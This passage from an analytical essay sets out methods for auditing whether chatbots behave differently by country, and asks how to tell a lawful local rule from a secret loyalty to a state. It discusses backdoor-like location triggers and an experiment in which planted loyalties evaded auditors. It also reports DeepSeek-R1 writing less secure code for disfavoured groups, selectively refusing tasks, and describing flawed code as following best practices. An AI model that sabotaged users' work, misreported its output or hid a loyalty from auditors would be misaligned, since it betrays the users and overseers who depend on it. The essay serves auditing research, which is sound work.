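The researchers sent identical prompts from new accounts on the same network, with memory switched off and the same settings on every account at a given company. They asked each question in a new chat and began each trial with a fresh browser profile. They ran five trials, rotating among several accounts, because a company may be testing different versions on different customers. With only one account in each country, a researcher could mistake such a test for a rule about location.

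An auditor testing rules based on IP address would change only the network location. The auditor should also hide the country from the people or software judging the answers, so that this information can't bias the judgments towards the expected result.

Tests in different countries need to run close together in time because companies change their services without announcing it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* repeated its tests throughout the summer of 2025. GPT-4.1's refusals of content about Israel rose substantially in August, and GPT-5 began refusing content about medication abortion in early September. OpenAI had announced neither change. A researcher who tested Germany in July and India in September could have mistaken either change for a difference between countries. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) calls even a named model "a moving target" for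 this reason. Wang and colleagues held every session until all were ready, then submitted the prompts within seconds of each other. A smaller team could alternate between countries, question by question.

#### How many queries it takes

Two friends can usefully test a single question with five new chats each. If the service refuses all five requests in Bangkok and none in London, the probability of such a complete split by chance is about 0.8%. With three chats each it would be 10%, which is too high to be strong evidence of a difference.

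An audit of a whole subject usually has to detect a smaller difference. The number of independent queries it needs in each country, *n*, depends on the two refusal rates, p₁ and p₂, and their average, p:

```
n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²
```

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% risk of a false alarm when the two rates are the same. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

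The Oversight Board's refusal rates for protest flyers and limericks can illustrate how many queries a researcher needs. The two rates, 14% and 34%, compare the countries that requests were about, rather than users' locations. A researcher needs about 71 queries per group to detect a difference that large, but about 5,000 per group to distinguish 14% from 16%, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the gap.

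These figures assume that each query adds independent information. Repeats of one question add less, because the service tends to treat them alike. If the correlation between repeats is 0.5, for example, five replies to one question provide about as much information as 1.7 independent replies. Asking the same questions in both countries recovers some of the lost information, because the researcher can compare the two countries' answers to each question.

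Repeating questions is still necessary to detect filters that work intermittently, as the output filters of the Chinese chatbots often did. If a filter blocks a question one time in five, five attempts have a 33% chance of missing it. It takes 14 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

#### Many countries and rare topics

A researcher who compares more countries should expect more false alarms. The largest study of user location covered twelve locations, which make 66 pairs. If a service treated all twelve alike, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about three false alarms on average.

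The simplest correction, the Bonferroni method, is to divide 5% by 66 and accept a difference only if its p-value is below about 0.00076. Telling 14% from 34% at that level takes about 160 queries in each location instead of 71. Wang and colleagues had 63 comparisons and used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the differences a study reports. A researcher interested only in Thailand and Britain can avoid most of the problem by choosing that pair before looking at any results.

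Rare restrictions are much harder to find. If a service restricts one topic in every 1,000, the probability that a random sample of *n* topics includes at least one restricted topic is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 topics. Asking about each topic five times in two countries would then take 30,000 queries. This would take 25 days at 150 queries every three hours, the limit that Wang and colleagues set themselves to avoid triggering the companies' defences.

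A researcher who tests a list of topics that a government is known to dislike would find more restrictions with fewer queries, but couldn't use the result to estimate how often ordinary users run into one.

### Websites and APIs

Researchers often use APIs to automate large numbers of queries cheaply. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* notes that companies rarely offer researchers special access to their chatbots, so anyone who wants to automate tests of a website usually has to build their own tools. Lipphardt and colleagues tried to automate the ChatGPT and Gemini websites for *Dual Standards*, but the sites' defences stopped them, so they entered every statement by hand.

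Two of the researchers, working together, and two language models then judged which answer to each statement, web or API, was more moderated, if either was. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 100, in which a judge picked the web answer or the API answer.

| Judge | Gemini: web | Gemini: API | ChatGPT: web | ChatGPT: API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
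| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All three judges picked the web answer more often, but how often varied widely. The human annotators saw a difference in only four of the ChatGPT pairs, while Claude saw a difference in 83, and the two reached the same verdict in 14% of cases. Chance could easily explain the human and GPT-4o results, since a fair coin often produces splits as uneven as 18 to 9, but Claude's verdicts are too lopsided for that. Gemini was also meant to be a judge, but it blocked every attempt.

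The separate classifier, which rated each answer on its own, flagged ChatGPT's web answers more often than its API answers (86% against 26%), but Gemini's web answers less often than its API answers (78% against 89%). The classifier's combined figures were higher for the web, so they don't show the opposite result for Gemini. For both products, the classifier flagged more answers from the interface with longer answers, so length may partly explain the results.

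*Dual Standards* is therefore weak evidence that websites are stricter, but there is much better evidence that websites and APIs behave differently. Wang and colleagues compared the two on nine standard tests, using seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average and gave more consistent answers. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 on the API.

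These gaps can also reverse between model versions. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 health questions to the ChatGPT website and OpenAI's API, three times each. The website asked the user for more information more often than the API did with GPT-5.3, but less often with GPT-5.4. The medical content differed much less than the style.

An audit through an API can miss restrictions that exist only in the app. A sensible audit would search for differences through the API, where queries are cheap, and then test a smaller set of questions in the app from both countries, including some for which the API showed no difference.

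### Testing whether two users have the same model

If a service uses a different model in one country, a researcher may be able to detect it without asking about anything sensitive. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that compares two collections of answers. Applied to countries, it would work like this:

1. Send the same 25 or so ordinary prompts from Bangkok and London, about ten times each.
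2. Measure how similar any two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same character.
3. Compare the average similarity within each city's answers with the average similarity between the two cities.
4. Shuffle the city labels many times and recalculate, to see how often chance alone produces so large a gap.

The third step uses this formula:

```
distance = similarity within Bangkok + similarity within London
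           − 2 × similarity between Bangkok and London
```

If users in both cities receive the same model with the same settings, the distance between the two sets of answers should be close to zero. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% to detect changes such as compression or watermarking. Gao and colleagues also used it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in 2024. Eleven gave answers that were detectably different from those of the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

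Training a model on one subject can also change its answers on others. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on computer code, and their test detected the change more than half the time using prompts based on Wikipedia. The test might therefore detect a version that a company has fine-tuned for one country, even if the prompts are unrelated to that country's politics.

The test has limits that matter for local law:

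| Difference between the countries | Would ordinary prompts reveal it? |
|---|---|
| A different model | Usually |
| A fine-tuned version of the same model | Often |
| A different system prompt | Possibly, but a harmless line giving the user's city could have the same effect |
| A filter that blocks certain topics | No, because ordinary prompts don't trigger it |
| Different web search results | Yes, but ordinary localisation would look the same |

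A positive result shows that something differs, but the researcher still has to find out what. A negative result does not rule out a narrow filter.

#### Later methods

Users cannot reliably identify a model by asking its name. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) used system prompts to tell models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba that they were Meta's Llama, and the models usually gave that name when asked. They also found that statistical equality tests did no better than chance when a provider replaced only 20% of answers with those of a compressed model.

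Honest providers may run the same model with different settings, so a difference in answers doesn't prove that a provider swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) first adjusts for these settings across the whole batch, then counts the individual answers that the advertised model would have been very unlikely to write. With 200 requests, it detected a provider that used another model for 10% of answers with at least 69% power in 13 of 16 test conditions. An equality test that allowed for the same range of honest settings had no power. But *API-TAIL* needs the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Gemini.

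Other methods look for changes over time. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which a model is almost evenly split between two next words, since a tiny change to the model can change which one it picks. This method costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest one that sees only the output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) presents a method that can detect a single step of further training, but only where an API reveals the probabilities of the chosen words. Researchers could probably adapt both methods to compare countries through an API, but consumer apps seldom offer the necessary controls. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that many techniques rely on internal access or on providers reporting the model's identity accurately.

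People in countries that a company doesn't serve may get the wrong model for commercial reasons. Many buy access through unofficial resellers, which Zhang and colleagues call shadow APIs. Eleven of the 24 resold models they tested failed an identity check. On a medical exam, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's API but about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues warn that a difference in behaviour doesn't reveal its cause, so a user in China who gets an odd answer about politics from a reseller can't assume that it came from a Google or OpenAI model.

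### What companies could provide

The company knows which version each user has, and could save people much of the work of finding out by disclosing it. A notice in the answer would be the most direct way to tell a user about a particular omission, but other measures would help people check whether such notices are complete.

The easiest way to let users tell which version they receive is to show a version identifier. Companies don't generally reveal the exact version behind each web answer, so Wang and colleagues had to match website models to API models as best they could. A model name alone would miss differences in filters, search and system prompts. A short code for the whole configuration would be more useful, and users in different countries could compare their codes in seconds. Some codes would differ for harmless reasons, so the company would also have to publish what each one means,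 and users would have to trust it to show the right code.

If a company published its system prompt for each country, users could see any written instruction about Thai law, but not the other layers. When Wang and colleagues added leaked system prompts to their API queries, the answers still did not reliably match the website's. The leaked copies may have been out of date, but the website may also differ from the API in ways that no prompt can reproduce.

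Researcher access would cover more of the product. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require companies that offer health AI to consumers to let researchers test the same product at scale. For questions about local law, this access should let researchers choose the country, account region and device, so that they don't need VPNs or foreign phones. A dishonest company could recognise the researchers' queries and treat them better, as Cai and colleagues warn can happen with standard tests, so researchers would still need some ordinary accounts to check the results.

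Cryptographic attestation lets users rely less on the company's word. The company runs the model in a protected part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment. The hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of the software and weights it has loaded, then signs it with a key that the company cannot copy. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a published one. The company can keep the weights secret, because any change to them would change the fingerprint.

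Hardware-based protection is already fairly practical for small models. Cai and colleagues ran a Llama model with eight billion parameters on one Nvidia chip, with and without the protection. With 64 requests at once, the protected version produced text about 3% more slowly and took 16% longer to begin its answer. Purely mathematical proofs need no special hardware but are much slower. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image-recognition model.

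Attestation still requires the company to take part and the user to trust the chip's manufacturer. It also covers only what runs inside the protected environment, so a filter on another server could change the answer without affecting the fingerprint. Even if every layer ran inside that environment, the two friends could see identical fingerprints and get different answers, because the same software can contain a rule that applies only in Thailand. An independent auditor would have to read the code that the fingerprint represents to find that rule.

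## A rule of the place or loyalty to a state

An auditor who found the rule about Thailand in the code would know why the user in Bangkok gets no leaflet, but not whether the company is obeying Thai law or serving the Thai government. The difference matters most for questions the law doesn't cover. A company that only obeys the law would answer those as it does anywhere else, whereas one that serves the government would favour it in those answers too.

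### Rules, loyalties and secrecy

A policy is a rule about what a service does in particular circumstances, such as refusing to write insults to the king for users in Thailand. Loyalty to a state extends beyond such rules, so a chatbot loyal to the Thai government might play down a corruption scandal in a ministry even if no law required it.

Secrecy is a separate question, because a company can publish or hide either one.

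| | People can find out | People cannot easily find out |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule** | Disclosed rule: Google.cn told searchers when it had removed results to comply with local law | Undisclosed rule: WeChat blocks messages without telling the sender or the recipient |
| **Loyalty** | Declared loyalty: a ministry offers a chatbot with a label explaining that it argues for government policy | Secret loyalty: a company sells a chatbot as neutral after training it to favour one government |

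A declared loyalty can still be dangerous. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that a small group could seize power with AI systems that secretly work for it. It also warns about systems openly loyal to a head of state, because soldiers and officials sometimes refuse illegal orders and such systems might not. But people can at least object to a loyalty they know about. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that public scrutiny, market pressure and governance may be able to deal with overt loyalties, such as those a company writes into a published model specification. These cannot address secret loyalties, so the paper calls for technical defences.

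Researchers define secret loyalty in slightly different ways. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* uses the term when someone has intentionally made a model advance a specific actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors, users or other affected people. The actor can be a nation-state, a company or an executive. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* uses a narrower definition, in which even the developer doesn't know about the loyalty. If a developer quietly agreed to favour a government, its model would be secretly loyal under the broad definition but perhaps not under the narrow one.

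The broad definition requires intention, so it excludes many of the biases researchers have measured. For example, GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English, according to *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had an obvious reason to want that. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 turned out to be consulting Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's information about its own origins.

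The definition also fails to separate loyalty to a state from compliance with its laws. Read literally, it counts WeChat's filter as a secret loyalty, even if Tencent does no more than the law demands, because Tencent built the filter on purpose, it serves the Chinese government, and users don't see it working. A clear notice would remove the secrecy, but it would not remove a chatbot's loyalty to a state. An assessment should therefore ask first whether a behaviour goes beyond the rules, and then whether the company hides it.

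Loyalty also comes in degrees. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* distinguishes subtly favouring someone from reasoning strategically about how to advance their interests. The measurements of chatbots described so far show favouritism at most. A chatbot that repeats a government's line about Taiwan can do much less harm than an AI agent that looks for opportunities to help that government while doing other work.

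### How a location condition resembles a backdoor

A location condition and a backdoor trigger both switch on behaviour that is otherwise absent. A tester who never sends a Thai location signal won't see a restriction that applies only in Thailand, just as a tester who never uses a backdoor's trigger won't see the hidden behaviour. Even a large number of normal answers therefore doesn't rule out either one.

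A geofenced filter that the company has published may be unjust, but it differs from a hidden loyalty to a state if engineers can remove it and auditors can inspect it. Testers know which condition to try and don't have to guess a trigger. Engineers can delete the filter without retraining the model, then check that answers in Thailand, for example, match those elsewhere. Auditors can read the rule and see which requests it caught.

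A real service may have only some of these properties. Tencent can easily remove WeChat's filter, but users can't see it. If OpenAI fine-tuned a version for one country and published a full description of it, the changes would be public but hard to remove or audit. If a developer trained a location condition into the weights and didn't disclose it, the condition would have none of the three properties and could fairly be called a backdoor.

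It also matters who made and who approved the change. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's behaviour. When an outsider plants a backdoor, the developer is one of the victims. A developer that adds a geofence has authorised it, so the geofence threatens integrity in this sense only if the developer keeps it secret.

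*A research agenda for secret loyalties* sorts loyalties by how many situations activate them and how much freedom the model has in choosing what to do. A filter that blocks insults to one king in one country is low on both scales. A model would be high on both if it looked for chances to help the Thai government in every conversation and chose its own methods.

Narrow loyalties can still be very hard to find. The agenda describes an experiment by Lamerton and Roger, who gave small Qwen models loyalties that appeared only under specific conditions. Under realistic conditions, auditors who could question the models but not look inside them failed to tell them apart from ordinary ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew roughly what kind to look for. The experiment is a good reason to want documents and access to the software as well as test results,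 but it isn't evidence that any commercial chatbot has such a loyalty.

### The argument that compliance is loyalty

Someone might object that the difference between a rule and a loyalty is an excuse. If a chatbot does what a government wants, why should the existence of a statute make it any less the government's instrument? The argument has four premises:

1. The service changes its answers because a government requires it to.
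2. The change serves that government's interests.
3. The change costs users something they wanted.
4. A system that serves a government's interests at its users' expense is loyal to that government.

The first premise is true of most compliance, but companies sometimes add to what a government requires. Google had a list of sites to remove from google.cn because of Chinese law, but Google's own staff chose the sites.

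Whether the second premise holds depends on the law in question. A lèse-majesté law protects the people who hold power, but a law against nonconsensual sexual images of real people mainly protects private individuals, and a court can enforce it against a minister as well as on a minister's behalf. A supporter of the argument could limit it to laws that protect rulers, and it would still cover most of the political restrictions in Thailand and China.

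The third premise also holds for some laws but not others. The person in Bangkok loses a leaflet she had good reason to want. The Grok user who can't use it to undress a colleague in a photo also loses something, but a company ought not to provide that service.

The fourth premise is the weakest. An accountant who files an honest tax return serves the treasury at her client's expense, but that doesn't make her loyal to the treasury. She claims every deduction the law allows, and she would stop applying the tax the day it was abolished. An accountant loyal to the treasury would skip a few deductions without mentioning them. The two might file identical returns for a client with no deductions, so one return may not be enough to tell them apart.

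The best argument against comparing censorship laws to tax codes is that censorship laws are often vague. To obey a rule like China's ban on damaging the country's image, a company has to predict what officials would dislike, which is also what a loyal company would do. A company willing to obey any law also gives a government almost everything a loyal company would, as long as the government puts its demands into law.

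The argument therefore fails as a general claim about geofences, but it is strong when the law is vague. People can check whether a company has done more than a clear, narrow statute requires, but they often can't when the statute is vague. In that case, they learn more from the company's own choices than from the law.

### Six tests

No standard method distinguishes a local rule from loyalty to a state, so the six tests below are a proposal. Each depends on something an outsider could in principle check.

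| Test | What a lawful local rule would look like | What should raise suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Would the behaviour end if the country repealed the law? | The company removes the restriction | The restriction stays, with no new reason |
| Does it stop at the border? | Users elsewhere get the usual service | Users elsewhere get the restriction too |
| Does it go beyond what the law demands? | The service withholds only what the law covers | The service also protects the government from lawful criticism |
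| Does it add advocacy or only withhold? | Something is missing | The service argues the government's case |
| Does the company conceal it? | Users see a notice that names the law | Users see an ordinary-looking answer |
| Does it act against the user? | The service declines to help | The service misleads users, reports them or damages their work |

The tests about repeal, the border, the law's demands and advocacy help distinguish a local rule from loyalty to a state. The concealment test measures secrecy, which can accompany either. The last test measures harm, and a published law could fail it badly, for example by requiring a chatbot to report its users to the police.

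Some failures have mundane explanations. A restriction might remain in a model after its law ends because nobody has paid for retraining, or apply abroad because a company checks where a phone was made. Added text isn't always advocacy either. New York's required reminder that a companion chatbot isn't human promotes no government's interests.

### The tests applied

In this table, "yes" always means that the case looks like a lawful local rule.

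| Case | Would end with the law | Stops at the border | Stays within the law | Only withholds | Disclosed | Doesn't act against the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's geoblock | Probably | By design | Unknown | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Public ChatGPT in the UAE | Probably | Planned | Unknown | Promised | Planned | Probably |
| UAE government version | Doubtful | Unknown | Doubtful | Doubtful | Unknown | Depends on the users |
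| Apple Intelligence in China | Unknown | No | Not abroad | Unknown | Partly | Unknown |
| Gemini 3 Pro on the King of Thailand | Unknown | No | No | Yes | Unreliably | Yes |

Grok's geoblock is the clearest example of a local rule, because it doesn't advance any state's political interests. But without a list of the places it covers, nobody can check whether X blocks more than each place's law requires.

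OpenAI's plans and promises are almost the only evidence of whether the public version of ChatGPT in the UAE will apply local law or favor the government. If OpenAI keeps its promises, any restrictions will follow a disclosed rule. Users could test this by asking about subjects that embarrass the government but that Emirati law does not restrict.

The government version is the most likely of the five to involve loyalty to a state. If Albergotti's source is right about what the UAE hoped for, the UAE would still want it even if parliament changed a statute. If OpenAI agreed, the loyalty would be declared to civil servants who knew about it, but secret from anyone who mistook the tool for ordinary ChatGPT.

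Apple Intelligence fails the border test because some phones keep the Chinese version abroad, but a simple rule based on the device is a more likely explanation than loyalty to Beijing. It matters more whether the adapted model produces arguments for the government's positions, which researchers will be able to test after the public release.

#### Where the tests mislead

Gemini 3 Pro's refusals to criticise the King of Thailand show that a system can fail several tests without being loyal to anyone. Google has no obvious reason to serve the Thai monarchy, and learned caution could explain the refusals. The tests can rule out a local rule as the explanation for a behaviour, but the behaviour may still be accidental rather than a sign of loyalty.

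Comparing countries would help separate loyalty from caution. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests checking whether a model reasons differently about actions that would benefit a particular party and actions that would harm it. A model loyal to Thailand should protect the Thai king more than the monarchs of other countries with similar laws, while a merely cautious model should treat them all about equally.

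*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with mostly Western models. R1's answers differed significantly from theirs on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China, but not on 100 about sensitive American politics, which suggests that the difference is specific to China. But a copy of R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service showed no such difference on the Chinese subjects. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence that the restriction is in the weights, unless Amazon's copy or its settings differ from the released model.

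Even a restriction specific to one country could be a rule of the place rather than a sign of loyalty to its state. Naseh and colleagues use the term "local censorship" for restrictions that one model has and comparable models lack, whether they reflect the developer's policies or its political beliefs. The category is useful for measurement, but it deliberately covers both rules and loyalty.

The tests conflict most sharply over R1's stock patriotic statements. These are advocacy, which suggests loyalty, but Chinese law requires providers to uphold "core socialist values", which may amount to requiring advocacy. Inside China, R1 could be following a rule that requires something like loyalty. The Interim Measures do not require such statements when someone in Stockholm runs the downloaded model, so there the same statement fails the border test as well.

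Advocacy on subjects outside China would be harder to explain by law. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* cites a 2026 report by Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which says that DeepSeek conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda when discussing Estonia's security. An intelligence service has an interest in warning people about China, so the claim needs independent testing. If the claim is right, DeepSeek does much more than decline to discuss Tiananmen Square.

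### Insecure code for disfavoured groups

Nearly all the evidence so far concerns what chatbots tell people. CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned groups or places that are politically sensitive in China. This is more worrying, because a system that writes worse code for people a government dislikes would be acting against its own users.

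#### What CrowdStrike did

The company wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. It then varied one sentence in the system prompt. The basic version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added details irrelevant to the task, which were a type of organisation, a political reference or both, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan".

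CrowdStrike sent every task five times with each of the 121 versions of the sentence, including the basic one, for a total of 30,250 requests per model. It ran R1's released weights directly, so no filter on DeepSeek's servers could have affected the results. Another language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 answers that a person had also scored, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

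R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt had no added words, and in 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike rounded this increase of about 43% up to "almost 50%". It also reported significantly less secure code when prompts mentioned Falun Gong or Uyghurs. A smaller model distilled from R1 showed the same biases, often more strongly.

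R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. Its written reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the task, followed by a one-line refusal. Since no outside filter was running, the refusals must come from the model's weights.

#### How strong the result is

The refusals are much better evidence than the insecure code. The 45% refusal rate is far from the other models' rates and fits what several teams have found about R1. The headline figure for insecure code is less convincing for three reasons.

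First, the 19% comes from prompts that mention neither Tibet nor industrial control systems, so the comparison changes two things at once. Code for industrial systems may be harder to secure whether or not the prompt mentions Tibet. An earlier press account, summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries*, put the figure for standard requests at about 23%. If that is the right comparison, mentioning Tibet added only about four percentage points.

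The gap could also be due to chance. Each version of the sentence produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the basic rate. If the answers are independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time. With 120 versions compared with the basic one, three or four such gaps should appear even if the added words had no effect.

Third, CrowdStrike published few of its other rates. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspected that CrowdStrike had chosen the most striking cases, and noted that readers can't tell what happened with Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings. A consistent rise across many prompts about Tibet would be far more persuasive than one large rise.

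In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes failing to reproduce CrowdStrike's result with several kinds of task and scoring. But in one version, about 85% of R1's code counted as vulnerable before any trigger was added, which left little room for an increase. The researchers also lacked a background in security and had to guess at details that CrowdStrike had left out. Their failure therefore casts some doubt on the result but does not refute it.

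#### Innocent explanations

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code for particular groups. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task changes its behaviour in unrelated areas. If R1 learned in training to associate Falun Gong with bad things, the name might make its work worse in general, even if nobody intended it.

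*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that training can make a model's behaviour depend on a condition nobody intended. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 models trained on data mixtures that included insecure code seemed well behaved in ordinary tests, but gave harmful answers when the system prompt was about coding. This makes CrowdStrike's explanation plausible, though the effect ran in the opposite direction, from bad code to bad behaviour elsewhere.

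The Islamic State results also favour an explanation other than loyalty to China. R1's code for that group contained nearly twice as many flaws as usual, according to Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests*. Governments worldwide regard the Islamic State as a terrorist group. A model would show this pattern if it did worse work for any group it had learned to associate with wrongdoing, or if it partly refused requests it classed as dubious.

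#### A related test in 2026

In May 2026 the American contractor Booz Allen tested newer models with similar prompts. Its *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt described a US government user. The vulnerability score rose by 130% for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and by 20% and 5% for the other two. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 showed no change, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 improved by 18%.

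Booz Allen's test used different models and a different main trigger from CrowdStrike's, so it doesn't replicate CrowdStrike's finding. Only 1,016 of the 3,389 test runs produced a vulnerability score, which makes a 5% change hard to interpret. Booz Allen acknowledges that it has no proof of intent. It also works for the US government and recommends banning Chinese models from government use, so it has a stake in the results.

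The study did make a useful comparison by requesting tools for American agencies in pairs, one aimed at China and the other at Russia. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* claims that every Chinese model refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian one "in all cases". But its chart shows average refusal rates of 2% to 80% for the China-related tasks across the five models. The Chinese models therefore can't have refused every time, though they may well have refused selectively.

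If a later study confirmed that a model wrote worse code for Tibetans, the behaviour would fail most of the six tests. No known law requires it, it would damage the user's work, and the user would get no warning. In one of CrowdStrike's examples, R1's response described its flawed payment code as following "PayPal's best practices". The Tibetan bank would need to fix its code whatever the cause, but investigators would still need evidence about the training to tell a secret loyalty from an accident.

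### Two models with the same answers

Suppose two companies each run a chatbot in a country whose president dislikes criticism. Both chatbots refuse to write leaflets against him, but only for users inside the country, and neither gives a reason. Their answers match however many questions they are asked. Yet one company is following a published statute, while the other has signed a private agreement with the president's office in return for a large contract.

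The two chatbots should arguably be treated alike, because a user who wants a leaflet is no better off with the first than with the second. Publishing an unjust statute doesn't make it just, and a private agreement to suppress instructions for making nerve gas would do less harm than many published laws.

People can do more about a statute than about a private agreement. A newspaper can print the statute, a lawyer can challenge it, and an opposition party can promise to repeal it. Other companies can see what it requires and what it doesn't cover. Users may not know that the agreement exists, and its two signatories can easily extend it to a new subject. A company that applies the statute without telling users could fix most of the secrecy with a notice, but an honest notice from a company following the agreement would have to reveal the deal.

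The six tests can distinguish the two chatbots only with evidence beyond their answers. Their behavior would differ if the law were repealed, but that hasn't happened yet. Comparing their restrictions with the law would distinguish them only if the agreement required more than the statute does. The most informative evidence today would be the contract, or the emails in which each company's staff explained why they were adding the restriction.

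The terms of the agreement also matter. If it only commits the company to obey the statute, it adds little. If it commits the company to protect the president's reputation, the two companies' answers match only by coincidence, and will differ once somebody asks about a subject the statute doesn't mention. If parliament repeals the statute, the company without the agreement can start writing leaflets immediately, while the other will have to choose between serving its users and honoring its contract.
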